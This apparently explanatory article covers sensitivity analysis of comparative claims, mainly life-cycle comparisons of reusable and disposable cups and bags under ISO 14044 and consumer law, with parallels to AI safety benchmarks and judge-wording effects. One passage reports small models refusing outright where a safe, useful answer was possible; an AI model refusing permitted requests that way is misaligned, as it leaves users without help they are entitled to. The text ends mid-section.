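# Sensitivity analysis of comparative claims in life-cycle assessment and AI safety

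## Comparative claims, break-even points and sensitivity analysis

A comparative claim ranks two options on some quality, such as environmental impact or safety. The ranking depends on both measurements and assumptions, and it can reverse when an assumption changes. Sensitivity analysis means recomputing a result under different assumptions to see whether the conclusion holds. Environmental scientists have used it since the 1990s in life-cycle assessment (LCA), which accounts for a product's environmental impacts from raw materials to disposal. Developers, academics and government bodies now also publish comparisons of AI models' safety, which depend on assumptions in much the same way.

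Ireland's government relied on a life-cycle comparison when it planned a levy on disposable cups for hot drinks. In an answer published by the Irish parliament, a minister put the break-even point at 10 to 20 uses, after which a reusable cup has a lower impact than the disposable cups it replaces (Oireachtas, 2023). The figure came from the government's regulatory impact assessment, and the minister noted that it agreed with a United Nations review of ten life-cycle studies. It depends on assumptions about the reusable cup's material (the ten studies cover plastic, ceramic, glass, bamboo and steel) and how the cup is washed, by machine or by hand, in hot or cold water. It also depends on the type of disposable cup and how that cup is disposed of, such as by recycling or landfill, and assumes that the owner keeps the reusable cup long enough.

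*SafeTune* (2026), a paper on reducing harmful output from language models, tested four small models on 137 prompts that invite harmful answers. Qwen3.5 0.8B gave harmful responses to 74.5% of the prompts and Gemma3 1B to 54.0%. Concluding that Gemma is the safer of the two assumes that the prompts resemble what real users would ask, and that the models are used with their default settings and no system prompt (the standing instructions that a company places ahead of a user's message). The percentages also depend on the rule for turning a model's three responses to each prompt into one verdict, and on who or what judged the responses. The conclusion also equates safety with the absence of harmful responses. Two other models in the experiment, Llama3.2 1B and Deepseek-R1 1.5B, gave few harmful responses, but often because they refused outright when a safe and useful answer was possible.

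### What the two kinds of assessment measure

A life-cycle comparison starts from a functional unit, the service on which the analyst compares two products. *Assessment of the environmental break-even point for deposit return systems* (Cottafava, Costamagna and colleagues, 2020) used one 0.4-litre serving of a draught drink, while *Environmental evaluation of single-use and reusable cups* used 1,000 litres of draught drinks. With either unit, the analyst compares one reusable cup with the many disposable cups that would do the same job.

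The analyst then lists the materials, energy and emissions behind that service and converts them into impact categories, such as climate change, acidification or water scarcity. A product can perform better than its competitor in one category but worse in another. The main result is for a baseline scenario, the set of assumptions the analyst treats as normal. HKUST's *Life Cycle Insights* describes a cup-rental study by two Hong Kong academics that accompanied a Greenpeace lending scheme. The study's baseline was light use, and its medium-use scenario doubled the average number of servings. The life-cycle standards define a comparative assertion as a claim that one product is environmentally better than, or equal to, a competitor with the same function, and they attach special duties to such claims.

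In AI safety, the counterpart of the product inventory is a benchmark, a fixed set of tasks or prompts on which evaluators score models. A judge, who may be a person or another AI model, decides whether each response counts as harmful. When the prompts are attempts to get round a model's safeguards, evaluators usually report an attack success rate, which is the share of attempts, or of attacker goals, for which the judge finds that the model produced the harmful behaviour sought. In *Comparison requires valid measurement*, Chouldechova, Cooper and colleagues (2026) stress that the judge is only a stand-in for the standard that people care about. They imagine a judge that marks a response as harmful whenever it contains the word "hibiscus", a precise rule that would produce scores unrelated to safety. The researchers work at Microsoft, which sells AI systems.

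### The break-even formula

A reusable item usually costs more to make than a disposable one, and its user recovers that cost a little at a time. Let P be the impact of making and disposing of the reusable item, w the impact of washing and moving it once, and s the whole impact of one disposable item. After n uses the reusable item has caused an impact of P + nw, and the disposables have caused ns. The two tie when

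P + nw = ns.

Moving nw to the right-hand side gives P = n(s − w), and so

n = P / (s − w).

Cottafava and colleagues derive the same expression with different symbols. The denominator is the saving per use, so the formula gives the number of uses needed to offset P.

Suppose that P is 200 grams of carbon dioxide equivalent and s is 12 grams, which is near the bottom of the 10 to 30 grams that Zero Waste Scotland gives for a single-use plastic cup. With efficient washing, at w = 2, each use saves 10 grams and the reusable cup breaks even after 20 uses. At w = 7, the saving falls to 5 grams and the break-even point doubles to 40 uses. At w = 12, each wash emits as much as a new disposable cup, so there is no saving and no number of uses will offset the original 200 grams. Above 12, the formula gives a negative number of uses, which has no physical meaning, because the reusable cup starts with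 higher emissions and the gap grows with every use.

The three inputs therefore affect the comparison differently. As Cottafava and colleagues note, production affects how many uses a cup needs to break even, while the use phase affects whether it can break even at all. In the example, halving P halves the number of uses needed, but no change in P is enough if washing the cup has a greater impact than using a disposable one.

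Their own results include both situations. The figures below are for a reusable polypropylene cup that travels by van to an industrial washer and back, a 20-kilometre round trip, and is incinerated for energy at the end of its life.

| Impact category | Uses to break even with a disposable polypropylene cup | Uses to break even with a disposable coated-cardboard cup |
|---|---|---|
| Climate change | 8 | 10 |
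| Ozone depletion | 9 | 25 |
| Acidification | never | 6 |
| Smog formation | 61 | 8 |
| Eutrophication | never | 7 |
| Non-renewable energy use | 9 | 23 |
| Water scarcity | never | 9 |

The reusable cup has a lower impact than cardboard in every category within 25 uses. It has a lower climate impact than thin disposable polypropylene after eight uses, but never a lower impact on acidification, eutrophication or water. A heavier reusable cup does worse. A glass one needs 35 uses to have a lower climate impact than disposable polypropylene and 55 to have a lower one than cardboard.

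Published break-even points for cups therefore differ without anyone having made an error. Upstream, an organisation that advocates reuse, puts the point at six uses for steel and polypropylene cups at events. *Environmental evaluation of single-use and reusable cups* found a break-even point of ten uses. A Dutch study by Campbell, Waegemaekers and colleagues (2020) found that the result depended on cup type, recycling, losses, transport and washing, and on the impact category. Losses need particular attention because the formula omits them. If the break-even point is 20 uses, the reusable cup has the advantage only if the average cup is used more than 20 times before someone breaks it or takes it home.

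### Four ways to vary the assumptions

The simplest sensitivity analysis changes one input at a time. The analyst sets an input to its lowest and highest plausible values, records the results, and returns it to its baseline before changing the next. A tornado diagram, a type of bar chart, then ranks the inputs by how far each one moved the result. The method takes little computation, and its results are easy to interpret because any change must come from the single input that moved. According to *Sensitivity analysis in real options studies* (2026), most researchers who don't specialize in sensitivity analysis take the term to mean only this method.

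One weakness is that a bar shows only two endpoints, while the break-even formula is strongly curved. Raising w from 2 to 3 in the example adds about two uses, and raising it from 7 to 8 adds ten. At 11 the break-even point is 200 uses, and at 12 there is none. An analyst can fix this by trying more values of each input, but that does not fix the other weakness, which is that inputs interact. If w alone rises from 2 to 10, the cup still breaks even after 100 uses. If s alone falls from 12 to 10, it breaks even after 25. If both happen together, it never breaks even, and testing one input at a time could not have shown this.

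*Why So Many Published Sensitivity Analyses Are False* (Saltelli, Aleksankina and colleagues, 2017) uses geometry to show how much analysts leave unexamined when they vary one input at a time. With three inputs, the possible combinations form a cube with the baseline at the centre. Varying one input at a time reaches the middle of each face but never a corner, so all the tested points lie within the largest sphere that fits inside the cube. That sphere fills about half of the cube. With ten inputs, the equivalent sphere fills only a quarter of one per cent of the space. This does not prove that the conclusion changes in the untested region. If the model is linear, the one-at-a-time results are enough to work out the rest.

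Life-cycle models are seldom linear, yet most sensitivity analyses of them vary one input at a time. *A critical perspective on uncertainty appraisal and sensitivity analysis* (Lo Piano and Benini, 2022) reviewed 344 articles on life-cycle assessment that dealt with uncertainty or sensitivity. Almost 190 used this method, only about 20 varied all inputs together, and eight more did both.

Combined scenarios change several assumptions at once in a way that makes practical sense. A festival scenario might pair distant industrial washing with high losses, and a café scenario might pair an on-site dishwasher with low ones. Cottafava, Brussa and colleagues (2024), in *Requirements for comparative life cycle assessment studies for single-use and reusable packaging*, object to studies that evaluate only one scenario, such as 20 reuses and a distance of 50 kilometres, and ask for scenario and sensitivity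 analyses that locate the break-even point. Several of them also signed an open letter, *Life Cycle Assessment Scientists Urge EU Policy Makers*, which calls comparisons without such analyses "simply inaccurate". That is too strong, because a single-scenario study may be accurate for its scenario, and the mistake is to generalise from it. Scenario analysis is also limited because the analyst picks the scenarios and the method doesn't estimate how likely each one is. A maker of disposables and a reuse company could therefore each publish realistic scenarios and reach opposite conclusions.

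Monte Carlo simulation estimates the probability that one option is better than another. The analyst assigns every uncertain input a range and a distribution. A computer then draws a random value for each input, recomputes the comparison, and repeats this many times, typically 10,000 in the articles that Lo Piano and Benini reviewed. The runs produce a spread of results, from which the analyst can calculate how often the reusable item performs better. Lo Piano and Benini suggest reporting comparisons as probabilities of this kind.

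Such a probability is only as reliable as the input ranges. If P is 200, s is 12, each cup lasts 40 uses and only w is uncertain, the reusable cup wins whenever w is below 7. It wins in 83% of runs if all values of w from 2 to 8 are equally likely, but in 42% if the range is 2 to 14. Only a minority of the reviewed studies justified their ranges and distributions, and most took default ones from commercial databases. Some assumptions, such as the choice of functional unit or the definition of "harmful", have no natural probability distribution, so the analyst has to run them as separate scenarios.

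A Monte Carlo spread on its own does not identify which inputs caused it. Global sensitivity analysis does, by varying all the inputs together and dividing the variance of the result among them. The basic measure for an input x and a result y is

V(E(y | x)) / V(y).

The first-order sensitivity index of an input x is the variance in the average result as x takes its different values, divided by the total variance. An index of 0.7 means that learning the true value of x would remove, on average, 70% of the variance in the result. Other indices also include the variance that arises only when x varies together with other inputs. For large models, these indices help show where to collect better data. *Global Sensitivity Analysis in LCA*, from the Swiss research institute PSI, notes that a life-cycle model can have hundreds of thousands of uncertain inputs, of which a small fraction drives the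 uncertainty.

The method takes a lot of computation on a model of that size, and it has the same weakness as Monte Carlo simulation. Francom and Nachtsheim (2025), in *A Review and Comparison of Different Sensitivity Analysis Techniques in Practice*, point out that it generally needs a probability distribution over the inputs, whereas a local analysis around one baseline point does not. Variance also doesn't quite measure what a buyer or regulator wants to know, which is whether an input could change which option comes out ahead. An input can account for most of the variance in a result without ever bringing the two options near a tie, while a minor input can reverse the ranking when the options are close.

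Saltelli and colleagues would use "sensitivity analysis" only for this division of uncertainty among inputs, and call the estimate of the total spread "uncertainty analysis". Economists and many life-cycle practitioners use "sensitivity analysis" for any check on whether a conclusion is robust. The broad sense is more useful for a comparative claim because the reader mainly wants to know whether the ranking holds. Saltelli and colleagues also suggest that modellers avoid the fuller methods partly because an honest treatment of every uncertainty may produce a spread so wide that the client does not want to see it.

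### Sampling error is a different problem

Many AI safety results come with a confidence interval, but this is not a sensitivity analysis. It usually shows only how much the score might have differed if the evaluators had drawn other prompts from the same source. In *SafeTune*, Gemma leads the other model by about 20 percentage points. If we treat the 137 prompts as a random sample and the two models' results as independent, the textbook formula gives a 95% interval of roughly 9 to 32 points for this gap. Gemma's lead is therefore unlikely to be due to chance in the choice of prompts.

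Testing a hundred times as many prompts would shrink the interval to a tenth of its width. The result would still apply only to default settings with no system prompt, and to one way of deciding what is harmful. If a system prompt made Qwen the safer model, the larger test would give the wrong ranking for users of that system prompt, and the narrower interval would make that ranking look more certain.

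Chouldechova and colleagues explain the distinction with a hypothetical clinical trial in which 65% of patients survive on a new treatment and 40% on the standard one. A significance test can show that the difference is unlikely to be due to chance, but it doesn't make the comparison valid if the researchers counted survival after two years in one group and three years in the other. No medical journal would accept that comparison, but the paper argues that similar mismatches are common in published attack success rates.

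A methodological choice can change a result much more than sampling error does. In *How Sensitive Are Safety Benchmarks to Judge Configuration Choices?*, Zhang (2026) collected six models' responses to the 400 requests in HarmBench, a widely used safety benchmark, and had one AI judge assess the same responses under twelve wordings of its instructions. The judge rated 13.3% of DeepSeek V3's responses harmful under one wording and 37.5% under another. With 400 requests, sampling error on a single score is at most about five points either way, so a reader given only one of those scores and its interval could not have known how different the other was.

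### Why the difference needs its own test

The ranking may still be useful despite a swing of 24 points, because an assumption that both options share can move both scores a long way without changing their order. In the cup example, suppose that each serving of coffee causes 50 grams of emissions in either cup. Counting the coffee raises both s and w by 50, so the difference s − w and the break-even point stay the same. If w is 2 without the coffee, the reusable cup is 200 grams ahead after 40 uses, whether or not the analyst counts the coffee. However, counting it reduces the percentage saving from 42% to 8%.

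A shared multiplier behaves similarly. If option A scores 10k and option B scores 12k, and the common factor k could lie anywhere between 0.5 and 2, A ranges from 5 to 20 and B from 6 to 24. The ranges overlap almost entirely, and A is lower for every possible k. An analyst who simulates the two options separately, with a fresh draw of k for each, will wrongly report many runs in which B wins. The remedy is to draw k once per run, use it for both, and record the difference. In statistical terms,

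Var(A − B) = Var(A) + Var(B) − 2 Cov(A, B),

and the covariance, the extent to which the two scores move together, is what the separate simulations discard.

A shared assumption does not always cancel, though. Dirtier electricity affects both cups, but it may affect hot washing more than the manufacture of a disposable. If it raises w from 2 to 7 and s only from 12 to 13, the break-even point moves from 20 uses to 34.

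In Zhang's data, the same judge, Claude Sonnet 4-6, scored all six models, including itself, under the same twelve wordings. GLM-5's harmful-response rate ranged from 7.9% to 26.6%, overlapping heavily with DeepSeek V3's range. Yet DeepSeek V3 had the higher rate under every wording, by 5.0 to 15.3 points, so the order of those two models is robust to the choice of wording even though neither score is. GPT-4.1's rate varied by only about two points, so its lead over DeepSeek V3 changed mainly with DeepSeek V3's rate, ranging from 10 to 32 points.

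GLM-5 and Claude Sonnet 4-6 had similar scores, and their order depended on the wording. GLM-5 had the higher rate under nine wordings, Sonnet had the higher rate under two, and they tied under the remaining one. This is a ranking reversal, which occurs when changing an assumption changes which of two options comes out better. The width of each model's range would not have revealed it, since DeepSeek V3's score varied more than either of theirs but always ranked last. Only comparing two models under each wording shows whether their order holds.

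## What standards and consumer law require of a public life-cycle comparison

A company that publishes a life-cycle comparison and claims that it follows the standards of the International Organization for Standardization (ISO) must test whether the result holds under other assumptions. ISO 14040 sets out the principles of life-cycle assessment, and ISO 14044 sets out the detailed requirements. The Bahamas Bureau of Standards & Quality's *Environmental management* (2006), a draft national standard, reproduces the full 2006 text of ISO 14044.

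ISO 14044 is still current, with amendments from 2017 and 2020. The 2017 amendment extended its reporting duties to product footprints, such as a carbon footprint on a label. *Life Cycle Assessment*, an August 2026 data sheet from Luxembourg's standards portal, Portail Qualité, lists only one new project in the responsible ISO subcommittee, and it concerns ways of tracking materials through supply chains, not a revision of ISO 14044. ISO 14067, the related standard on product carbon footprints, is changing sooner. ESG Post's *ISO and GHG Protocol appoint joint working group for global product standard* describes a joint effort to align it with the GHG Protocol, a widely used set of greenhouse gas accounting rules.

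### When the duties apply

The strictest duties apply to a study meant to support a public comparative assertion. Clause 3.6 defines comparative assertions to include claims of equivalence, such as a manufacturer's advertisement that its paper cup is no worse than a reusable one. Clause 4.2.2 requires the study to state at the outset whether it is meant to support a public assertion of this kind. The extra duties do not apply to a café chain that compares cups only to decide which to buy and keeps the result to itself.

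The duties can apply even when a company compares two of its own products, because the definition refers to a competing product, not a competing company. A firm that makes both paper and reusable cups therefore needs a panel review before it advertises one as greener than the other. It is less clear whether two designs of the same product compete. If the firm changes the lining of its paper cup and advertises the environmental improvement, the suppliers of the old lining have much the same interest in a fair comparison as a rival cup maker would. The definition can be read to cover that case, but practitioners disagree.

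Splitting the work in two does not avoid the duties. Suppose a firm commissions separate, non-comparative studies of its paper cup and its reusable cup, then advertises the difference between the results. Read literally, the standard still applies, because the firm intended to use both studies in a public comparison. But in practice, panels mostly review studies that themselves contain the comparison.

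Clause 5.2 imposes a lighter duty that covers far more studies. Anyone who communicates a life-cycle result to an outsider, in any form, must prepare a "third-party report" and make it available to that outsider. The third party is the reader, though the name misleads people into thinking that a third party has checked the report. The report must name who commissioned the study and who carried it out, and state the assumptions, limitations and data sources. The company can leave out confidential information and need not put the report on a website, but it cannot treat the whole report as confidential and still claim to follow the standard. If a poster cites an ISO-conforming study to claim that a reusable cup is better after 20 uses, anyone who reads the poster is entitled to see the assumptions behind that number.

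### What the study has to contain

ISO uses "shall" for requirements and "should" for recommendations, and most of the rules on comparisons are requirements. Clause 4.2.3.7 requires analysts to compare products using the same functional unit and equivalent methods for system boundaries, data quality and impact assessment, and to report any differences. Clause 4.2.3.2 covers products that do more than one job. If a reusable cup also keeps coffee warm but the functional unit counts only servings, the analyst has to explain the omission or add a way of keeping coffee warm to the system it is compared with.

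A public comparison needs an impact assessment as well as an inventory of emissions and materials. Clause 4.4.5 requires a sufficiently comprehensive set of impact categories and a separate comparison in each. It also prohibits weighting, in which an analyst multiplies the results for climate, water and other categories by chosen factors and adds them up. The reason, given in clause 4.4.3.4, is that weights express values, and people with different values will reach different rankings from the same results.

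Under the rule, an advertiser could not weigh the climate advantage that the polypropylene cups in Cottafava and colleagues' study gain after eight uses against their permanent disadvantage on acidification to claim that they are better overall. Even a product that did better in every category could not be called superior on that basis alone, because the same clause bars an impact assessment from being the sole basis for such a claim. One reason is that the assessment does not predict whether emissions will exceed a harmful threshold in a particular place. The ban on weighting keeps the analyst's values out of the final score, though the analyst still chooses the categories, and shoppers who want a single answer have to weigh the categories themselves.

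Clause 4.4.5 also requires these studies to include sensitivity and uncertainty analysis. Clause 4.5.3.3 requires the study to base its interpretation on "detailed sensitivity analyses", and clause 5.3.1 requires the report to include the results and evaluate whether the differences between the products are significant.

The standard does not prescribe which assumptions to vary, how far to vary them, or whether to look for a break-even point. Annex B, which is guidance, suggests varying assumptions by a range such as 25% either way, and gives a change of more than 10% in the result as an example of a significant one. In the earlier cup example, where the reusable cup breaks even after 20 uses, changing each of the three inputs by 25%, one at a time, moves the break-even point only between 15 and 29 uses. Changing all three against the reusable cup raises it to about 38. A fixed percentage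 is a poor substitute for the range that occurs in real kitchens and festivals, because here it misses the case in which washing is so wasteful that the reusable cup never breaks even.

The annex does, however, contain two invented examples in which an assumption changes the ranking.

| Result compared | Assumption | Option A | Option B |
|---|---|---|---|
| Hard coal demand, in megajoules | Shared inputs divided by mass | 1,200 | 800 |
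| Hard coal demand, in megajoules | Shared inputs divided by economic value | 900 | 900 |
| Climate impact, in carbon dioxide equivalent | Warming effect over 100 years | 2,800 | 3,200 |
| Climate impact, in carbon dioxide equivalent | Warming effect over 500 years | 3,600 | 3,400 |

The coal example concerns allocation, which means dividing a process's inputs among its products. Dividing them by mass gives option B a clear advantage, but dividing them by economic value produces a tie. The annex's conclusion that no real difference exists between the options is too strong, because the figures show only that B's advantage depends on the allocation rule.

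In the climate example, greenhouse gases trap heat for different lengths of time, so their relative importance depends on the period over which the analyst adds up their effects. Option A scores 400 units lower than B over 100 years but 200 units higher over 500. B's score rises by only 6.25% with the longer period, less than the annex's example of a significant change, but A's rises by 28.6%, so the ranking reverses.

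Under clause 4.5.3.3, a sensitivity check that finds no significant difference does not automatically show that no difference exists. A study with poor data might miss a real difference between two cups, so its sponsor could not safely advertise them as equal.

### What a critical review panel checks

Clause 6.1 requires a panel to conduct the critical review of any study intended to support a public comparative assertion. Under clause 6.3, the commissioner, who pays for the study, should choose an external independent expert as chair, and the chair should choose the other reviewers. The panel has at least three members and may include government agencies, campaign groups, competitors and other affected industries. The study report must contain the panel's findings and the practitioner's comments and responses, so a reader can see which objections the practitioner accepted.

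Letting the commissioner choose the chair is a compromise. *Guidelines for Critical Review of Product LCA* (Weidema, 1997) suggested that an independent third party choose instead, because a reviewer is more credibly independent if neither the commissioner nor the practitioner picked them. Weidema, a life-cycle consultant, noted that cost had been the main argument against reviews and estimated that a thorough one takes about 10% of a study's time and budget. He thought that reviewing the study after the scope, the data collection and the conclusions would offset much of this, since a bad assumption takes less work to correct before results are built on it.

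ISO later wrote separate rules for reviewers. The first version, a technical specification titled *Environmental management* (2014), defines an independent external expert as someone who is not employed by the commissioner or the practitioner, took no part in the study and has no vested interest in its outcome. Panel members who join as interested parties do not have to meet that definition. A competitor can therefore join as an interested party, and it has a motive to look for weaknesses that a neutral expert might miss.

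A full international standard, ISO 14071, replaced the specification in October 2024. The foreword to ISO's *Environmental management* (2024) lists the main changes as additional specifications for the review process and corrections of inconsistencies. The new standard covers reviews during a study or at its end, the selection and replacement of reviewers, and the separate tasks of the chair and the other reviewers. According to BSI, the British standards body, it also sets out the competencies that each reviewer and the panel as a whole need, and an annex has a sample declaration for reviewers to attest to their independence and competence.

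ISO 14071 makes each reviewer personally responsible and puts content before form, rather than setting up an accreditation scheme in which an outside body licenses reviewers. This leaves room for expert judgement, but the public has no regulator to complain to if a panel is lenient. Readers have to rely on the reviewers' names and affiliations and on the published exchange of comments.

Under clause 6.1, the panel must ensure that the methods follow the standard and are scientifically and technically valid, that the data are appropriate and reasonable for the study's goal, that the interpretation reflects the study's limitations, and that the report is transparent and consistent. Reviews differ in depth, and the 2014 specification let reviewers leave out the inventory model or the individual data sets if they documented the omission. Weidema recommended checking at least 10% of the data,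 mostly the figures that most affect the result, plus some chosen at random.

Reviewers have less control over what the study compares. ISO noted in 2014, citing ISO 14040, that a critical review can neither verify nor validate the commissioner's goals or how people use the results. Suppose a maker of disposable cups commissions a study comparing them with reusable cups at festivals, where a van takes the reusable cups to a distant washer. The panel can reject an unrealistic distance or an outdated electricity figure, and it can ask for a sensitivity analysis with a nearer washer. But if the festival scenario is realistic, the panel has no clear ground for insisting on a café scenario, even if far more people drink in cafés. Its approval also doesn't cover a later advertisement that omits the word "festival".

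Weidema made a similar point about the choice of products to compare, which the standards of his time hardly covered. He thought reviewers could raise it under their general duty to judge scientific validity, and should check that the choice of data did not unduly favour the companies paying for the study. A firm chair can therefore press for a fairer baseline scenario, but the standard does not require the panel to certify that the baseline is the fairest available. As a result, a study can pass review and still be disputed, as happened with studies of fast-food packaging.

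### What gives a voluntary standard force

ISO 14044 is not legally binding by itself. Clause 1 excludes contractual and regulatory purposes, registration and certification from the standard's intended uses, and according to the introduction, ISO does not intend the standard to change an organisation's legal obligations. But governments can give a standard legal force. In the Bahamas, for example, the responsible minister can make a national standard compulsory on the recommendation of the country's Standards Council.

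More often, the panel requirement has force because sponsors want to claim that they followed the standard. A third-party report must state that the study meets the requirements of ISO 14044, and a sponsor that skips a mandatory panel cannot truthfully say this. The sponsor can still publish the comparison without mentioning ISO, but it then loses the credibility that the reference would bring, and business customers, journalists and competitors can ask why the study had no panel. ISO describes critical review as a key feature for the acceptance of comparative studies, and many sponsors pay for one even when the standard does not require it.

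Consumer law applies whether or not a company mentions ISO, and it generally requires advertisers to be able to prove their claims. A reviewed life-cycle study is one way to do that.

### Consumer law in the European Union, the United States and Britain

The European Union's directive on empowering consumers for the green transition, Directive 2024/825, required member states to apply its rules from 27 September 2026. It amends the Unfair Commercial Practices Directive, under which courts and authorities can require a trader to produce evidence for factual claims. The new rules ban generic claims such as "environmentally friendly" unless the trader can demonstrate recognised excellent environmental performance. They also ban sustainability labels unless they are based on a certification scheme or established by a public authority, and claims that a product has a neutral or reduced climate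 impact because its maker bought carbon offsets.

A specific comparison, such as a claim that a cup has a lower carbon footprint than a named competitor's, is not this kind of generic claim, but it still must not mislead. Under a separate rule in the directive, traders that offer product comparisons as a service and give consumers environmental information must explain the method of comparison, the products and suppliers it covers, and how they keep the information up to date.

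The European Commission's proposed Green Claims Directive of 2023 would have gone further by requiring companies to support comparative claims with equivalent data and assumptions for both products, and to have an independent verifier approve environmental claims before publication. Companies would then have legally needed something like a critical review before advertising such claims. In June 2025 the Commission said it intended to withdraw the proposal, after objections to the burden on very small businesses, and the Council presidency cancelled the final negotiating session. The 2024 directive does not generally require advance verification.

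The US Federal Trade Commission (FTC) explains how it applies the law against deceptive advertising to environmental claims in its Green Guides, last revised in 2012. The guides are not binding rules, so the FTC has to show in each case that an advertisement is deceptive. Under the guides, marketers should have a reasonable basis for every environmental claim, which often means competent and reliable scientific evidence. They should also make clear what they are comparing. In one example, an advertiser promotes tiles with "20% more recycled content" without saying whether it is comparing them with its own earlier tiles or a competitor's. The guides do not require a life-cycle assessment or a review panel.

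The British advertising code requires advertisers to base environmental claims on the full life cycle of the product unless the advertisement states otherwise. A comparison such as "greener" needs a clear basis, and advertisers must hold documentary evidence before they publish an objective claim. The Advertising Standards Authority (ASA), a self-regulatory body funded by a levy on advertising, enforces the code. It cannot impose fines, but it can have an advertisement withdrawn and refer persistent offenders to a statutory regulator. Since April 2025, the Competition and Markets Authority has itself been able to fine companies up to 10% of worldwide turnover for breaching consumer law.

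The ASA applied these rules to Ryanair in February 2020. The airline had called itself Europe's "lowest emissions airline" and defended the claim with figures for carbon dioxide per passenger-kilometre, pointing to its young fleet and full aircraft. The ASA found the evidence inadequate. One ranking that Ryanair submitted dated from 2011, so it was of little value for a claim published in 2019, and it omitted some well-known airlines. The ASA also objected that the advertisements did not mention seating density, which affects the result because fitting more seats into the same aircraft spreads its emissions over more passengers. It told Ryanair not to run the advertisements again in the same form and to hold adequate evidence for future environmental claims.

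## Cotton bags and plastic bags: the Danish figures of 7,100 and 20,000 uses

In February 2018 the Danish Environmental Protection Agency published *Life Cycle Assessment of grocery carrier bags* (Bisinella, Albizzati and colleagues, 2018), a study of the bags sold in Danish supermarkets. Citing it, journalists reported that a cotton bag needs 7,100 uses to match a plastic one, or 20,000 if the cotton is organic. The agency had commissioned the study from the Technical University of Denmark, whose researchers had three months and no budget for extensive data collection. Using the same bags and the same model, they also calculated counts for climate change alone, which are 52 for conventional cotton and 149 for organic.

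### How the study counts reuses

The functional unit is one trip home from a Danish supermarket in 2017 with 22 litres of shopping weighing 12 kilograms, in a newly bought bag. Those are the average capacities of the reference bag, a soft bag of low-density polyethylene (LDPE) that shoppers could buy in every supermarket surveyed. It weighs 24 grams, against 232 grams for the average conventional cotton bag. Where another kind of bag could not hold the full volume or weight, the researchers assumed the shopper would buy two.

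The model has three disposal options. An incinerator burns the bag and recovers electricity and heat, a recycler turns it into new material, or the owner uses it once as a bin liner before incineration. Each option is credited for what it replaces, such as energy from another source or a bin liner the household no longer buys. The plastic bag's climate impact is 110 grams of carbon dioxide equivalent if it is incinerated directly, 82 if it is recycled and 72 if it is first used as a bin liner. The published counts all assume the plastic bag is used as a bin liner.

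If A is the life-cycle impact of the alternative bag and L that of the plastic one, the number of reuses x is

x = (A − L) / L.

This is the break-even formula with no washing, minus one because the first trip isn't counted. A conventional cotton bag has a climate impact of about 3,800 grams. Dividing by 72 gives 53 uses in all, or 52 after the first. Leaving out washing favours cotton, and so does assuming that the plastic bag makes only one shopping trip. If it makes two, the cotton bag needs twice as many uses, which is why Bisinella and colleagues describe their counts as minimums.

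A household that shops once a week would reach 52 reuses in a year and 149 in almost three years. It would need about 137 years to reach 7,100 and 385 to reach 20,000.

### One count from fifteen indicators

The researchers calculated a separate count for each of 15 environmental indicators and reported the highest as the count for "all indicators". In the table below, the counts for climate change, ozone depletion and water are the published ones. The others are approximate because they are derived from the study's published, rounded scores for bags that end up as bin liners.

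| Indicator | Reuses, conventional cotton | Reuses, organic cotton |
|---|---|---|
| Climate change | 52 | 149 |
| Fossil resources | 64 | 180 |
| Smog formation | 65 | 190 |
| Mineral resources | 99 | 270 |
| Human toxicity, cancer | 150 | 440 |
| Marine eutrophication | 210 | 610 |
| Ecosystem toxicity | 230 | 630 |
| Acidification | 270 | 760 |
| Ionizing radiation | 310 | 900 |
| Particulate matter | 390 | 1,100 |
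| Terrestrial eutrophication | 1,000 | 3,000 |
| Water use | 1,400 | 3,800 |
| Ozone depletion | 7,100 | 20,000 |
| Freshwater eutrophication | never | never |
| Human toxicity, non-cancer | never | never |

A conventional cotton bag used once a week for ten years has a lower impact than the plastic bags it replaces on ten of the 15 indicators, and an organic cotton bag does on five. For conventional cotton, the median number of uses needed to match plastic bags is about 270, and the number for ozone depletion is five times the next highest.

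The highest count suits a buyer who insists that the new bag be no worse than the old one on any indicator. It does not show when cotton becomes better overall, because plastic is worse on other indicators well before that count. After 54 trips, the plastic bags needed for the same trips have a higher climate impact than the cotton bag. Between 54 and 7,100 trips, each option is better on some indicators, so a buyer has to decide which ones matter, much as an evaluator has to choose among AI benchmarks.

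The last two rows of the table read "never", a label the study does not use. On both indicators the plastic bag scores below zero, because the model credits it with the pollution avoided when the incinerator's electricity and heat replace other sources. Taken literally, this means that each plastic bag a shopper avoids makes both problems slightly worse, so no number of reuses is enough. The formula then gives a negative number. The study's all-indicator counts of 43 for unbleached paper bags and 84 for recycled PET bags match the freshwater results with the minus signs dropped, so they are not break-even points.

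The plastic bag's freshwater credit is small, at under half a milligram of phosphorus equivalent per bag, and it depends on the disposal option. If shoppers recycle the plastic bag, its freshwater eutrophication score becomes positive, and conventional cotton breaks even on that measure after about 600 reuses.

### The data behind the ozone figure

Critics correctly attributed the large figures to the ozone depletion indicator, and Bisinella and colleagues give the same explanation in a footnote. Without that indicator, they put the highest number of uses at 1,400 for conventional cotton and 3,800 for organic. Both figures come from water use, which the study measures in litres without accounting for whether the water comes from a dry region.

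The conventional cotton bag's ozone score is equivalent to 10 milligrams of CFC-11, a phased-out refrigerant, compared with 0.0014 milligrams for the plastic bag. Growing and processing the cotton accounts for practically all of the cotton bag's score. The figures come from a single dataset in Ecoinvent, a commercial life-cycle database, which averages cotton production in China, India, Latin America and Turkey.

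Other bags in the study show how unusual that dataset is. The researchers assumed that the composite bag is 80% jute, 10% polypropylene and 10% cotton, yet the cotton causes 97% of the ozone impact of making it. In the non-woven polypropylene bag, the cotton sewing thread causes 72% of that impact. The researchers could compare several LDPE datasets before choosing one, but they had fewer for textiles and could not test them as thoroughly.

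Some critics trace the ozone damage to irrigation. Fossil fuels power the pumps, and gases used in transporting those fuels harm the ozone layer. If that is correct, the figure should not be applied to all cotton, because a farm that irrigates little or pumps with renewable electricity would do much less damage.

The count also depends on how small the plastic bag's score is. Making the bag causes 0.0030 milligrams of ozone impact, and disposal credits reduce the total by about half. If only the plastic bag's production were counted, conventional cotton would need about 3,300 reuses. If shoppers recycled the plastic bag, its ozone score would be four times as high, partly because recycling uses energy and burning less plastic recovers less energy. The count for conventional cotton would then fall from 7,100 to about 1,800, but its climate count only from 52 to 45.

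### Why organic cotton scores almost three times worse

The Danish survey found only one organic cotton bag. It held 20 litres, just short of the required 22, so the researchers counted two bags to meet the volume requirement. A single bag could carry 50 kilograms, more than four times the required weight.

The study also assumes that organic farms harvest 30% less cotton from the same land. This figure comes from a field trial in India and is the middle of a published range of 20% to 40%. The model therefore adds 30% to the impact of each kilogram of cotton. If everything else on the farm stayed the same, a 30% smaller harvest would add 43%, so using 30% favors organic cotton. The remaining difference between the organic and conventional bags is mostly due to weight, as the organic bag weighs 252 grams, 20 more than the conventional one.

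Removing the two assumptions separately and then together gives these counts.

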